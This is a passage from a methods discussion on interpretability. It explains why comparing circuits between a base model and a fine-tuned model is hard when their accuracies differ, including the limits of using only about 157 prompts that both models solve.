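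Matching accuracy is the hardest condition to meet. If the base model is right on 16% of prompts and the fine-tuned model on 93%, a comparison over all prompts mostly compares wrong answers with right ones. The researcher can use only the prompts that both models get right, but few may remain. The base model in Wang, Hu and colleagues' study could solve only about 157 of the 1,000 sequence problems held back from training. With at most that many usable prompts, and a standard deviation across prompts equal to the mean effect (a CV of 1), the relative error for a single component's effect is at least 8%, which is too large to rank components with similar effects.

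These 157 problems are also likely to be the easiest. A circuit that persists on them shows that the model kept an existing ability, but it doesn't show how the model learned to solve the rest. On the problems that only the fine-tuned model solves, the base model has no successes to compare with. The researcher can still disable the new circuit's components in the base model on other tasks to see whether fine-tuning gave existing parts a new use.
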